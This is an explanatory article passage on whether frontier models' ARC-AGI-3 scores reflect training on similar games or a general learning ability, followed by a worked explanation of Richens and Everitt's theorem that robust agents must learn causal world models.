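The rise shows that frontier models can now learn the rules of a short, unfamiliar game from very little experience, but not how they gained this ability. Companies may have trained them on huge numbers of similar games, so that the private games fell inside the training distribution. More general training may also have made them better at learning. Both explanations can be true, as AdA illustrates, because practising on many games is one way to acquire a general skill of working out rules.

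The ARC Prize Foundation believes the first explanation applies to its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. A company could get a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program had checked, millions of times. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen such puzzles, but it doesn't show how many it had seen or whether anyone had targeted the test.

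The 25 public games would let a company do the same for ARC-AGI-3. The official leaderboard is meant for models without special preparation, but the foundation cannot inspect their training data. A specially prepared model could also use fewer actions than people, just as someone who had practised thousands of puzzle games would beat an ordinary member of the public.

Keeping the test games private rules out only the simplest kind of memorisation. In its testing policy, ARC Prize says it requires model providers not to retain the games, and compares scores on public and private games for signs of a leak. That comparison requires knowing which set is harder, but the policy describes the public games as harder, while the paper on the benchmark describes them as easier.

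A model can do well on static puzzles and still do poorly in interactive games. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Its developers may have trained it on grid puzzles and not on games, or learning by interaction may be a separate ability.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of one model on different numbers of games, as Zeng and colleagues did with puzzles, and counting the actions each copy needs in games of an entirely different design. If extra practice helped only with similar games, that would support the first explanation. Without such an experiment, or the companies' training records, the scores are compatible with either explanation. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games are deterministic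 and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

### What an agent must know about causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argue that an agent that does well under many changes to its environment must know a causal model of it, which specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly. Unlike a record of correlations, a causal model predicts what will happen if someone intervenes.

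Suppose a light in the lobby is usually on when the left-hand corridor is crowded. The light might draw people to the corridor, or lunchtime might explain both. In either case, a robot can avoid the crowd by turning right whenever the light is on. But if an engineer switches the light on by hand, the best choice depends on whether the light draws people there. A robot that chooses well under this and similar changes must have information about causes.

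The proof recovers that information from the agent's choices. Say the left-hand corridor earns the robot 1 point if it is clear and 0 if it is crowded, while the right-hand one always earns 0.5. The corridor is crowded with unknown probability p. The engineer now blocks it on a random fraction q of trips and tells the robot the value of q, but not which trips. Turning left earns (1 − q)(1 − p) on average, so an optimal robot changes from left to right when

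(1 − q)(1 − p) = 0.5

If the robot's choice changes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.2. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.05 points, the change may happen anywhere between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, so p is between 0.11 and 0.27. The engineer can find out whether the light affects the crowd by repeating the procedure with the light forced on and with it forced off.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, if an agent has zero regret under a large family of such changes, its policies determine the causal model. If its regret is small, they determine the model approximately. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out a good policy for any of the changes. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the other variables that affect its reward, so the theorem applies better to single choices than to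 long sequences of actions. The later theorem is about agents given different goals in a fixed environment.

The theorem requires low regret under every change in the family, and broad training does not guarantee this. The training objective is an average, which can stay high even if the agent fails completely in a rare environment. The training environments may also leave out the changes that matter. If the light and the crowd go together in all 10,000 training buildings, the robot can do well without learning which causes which. Domain randomisation comes closer to meeting the requirement when it varies each feature independently, because this breaks such correlations. Minimax-regret training also comes closer, because it gives full weight to the environment where the agent's regret is highest.

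The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to find that out, and the actions they use to do so count against them. An agent that does well after exploring may have got its causal information during the test, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either broad training or fast learning.
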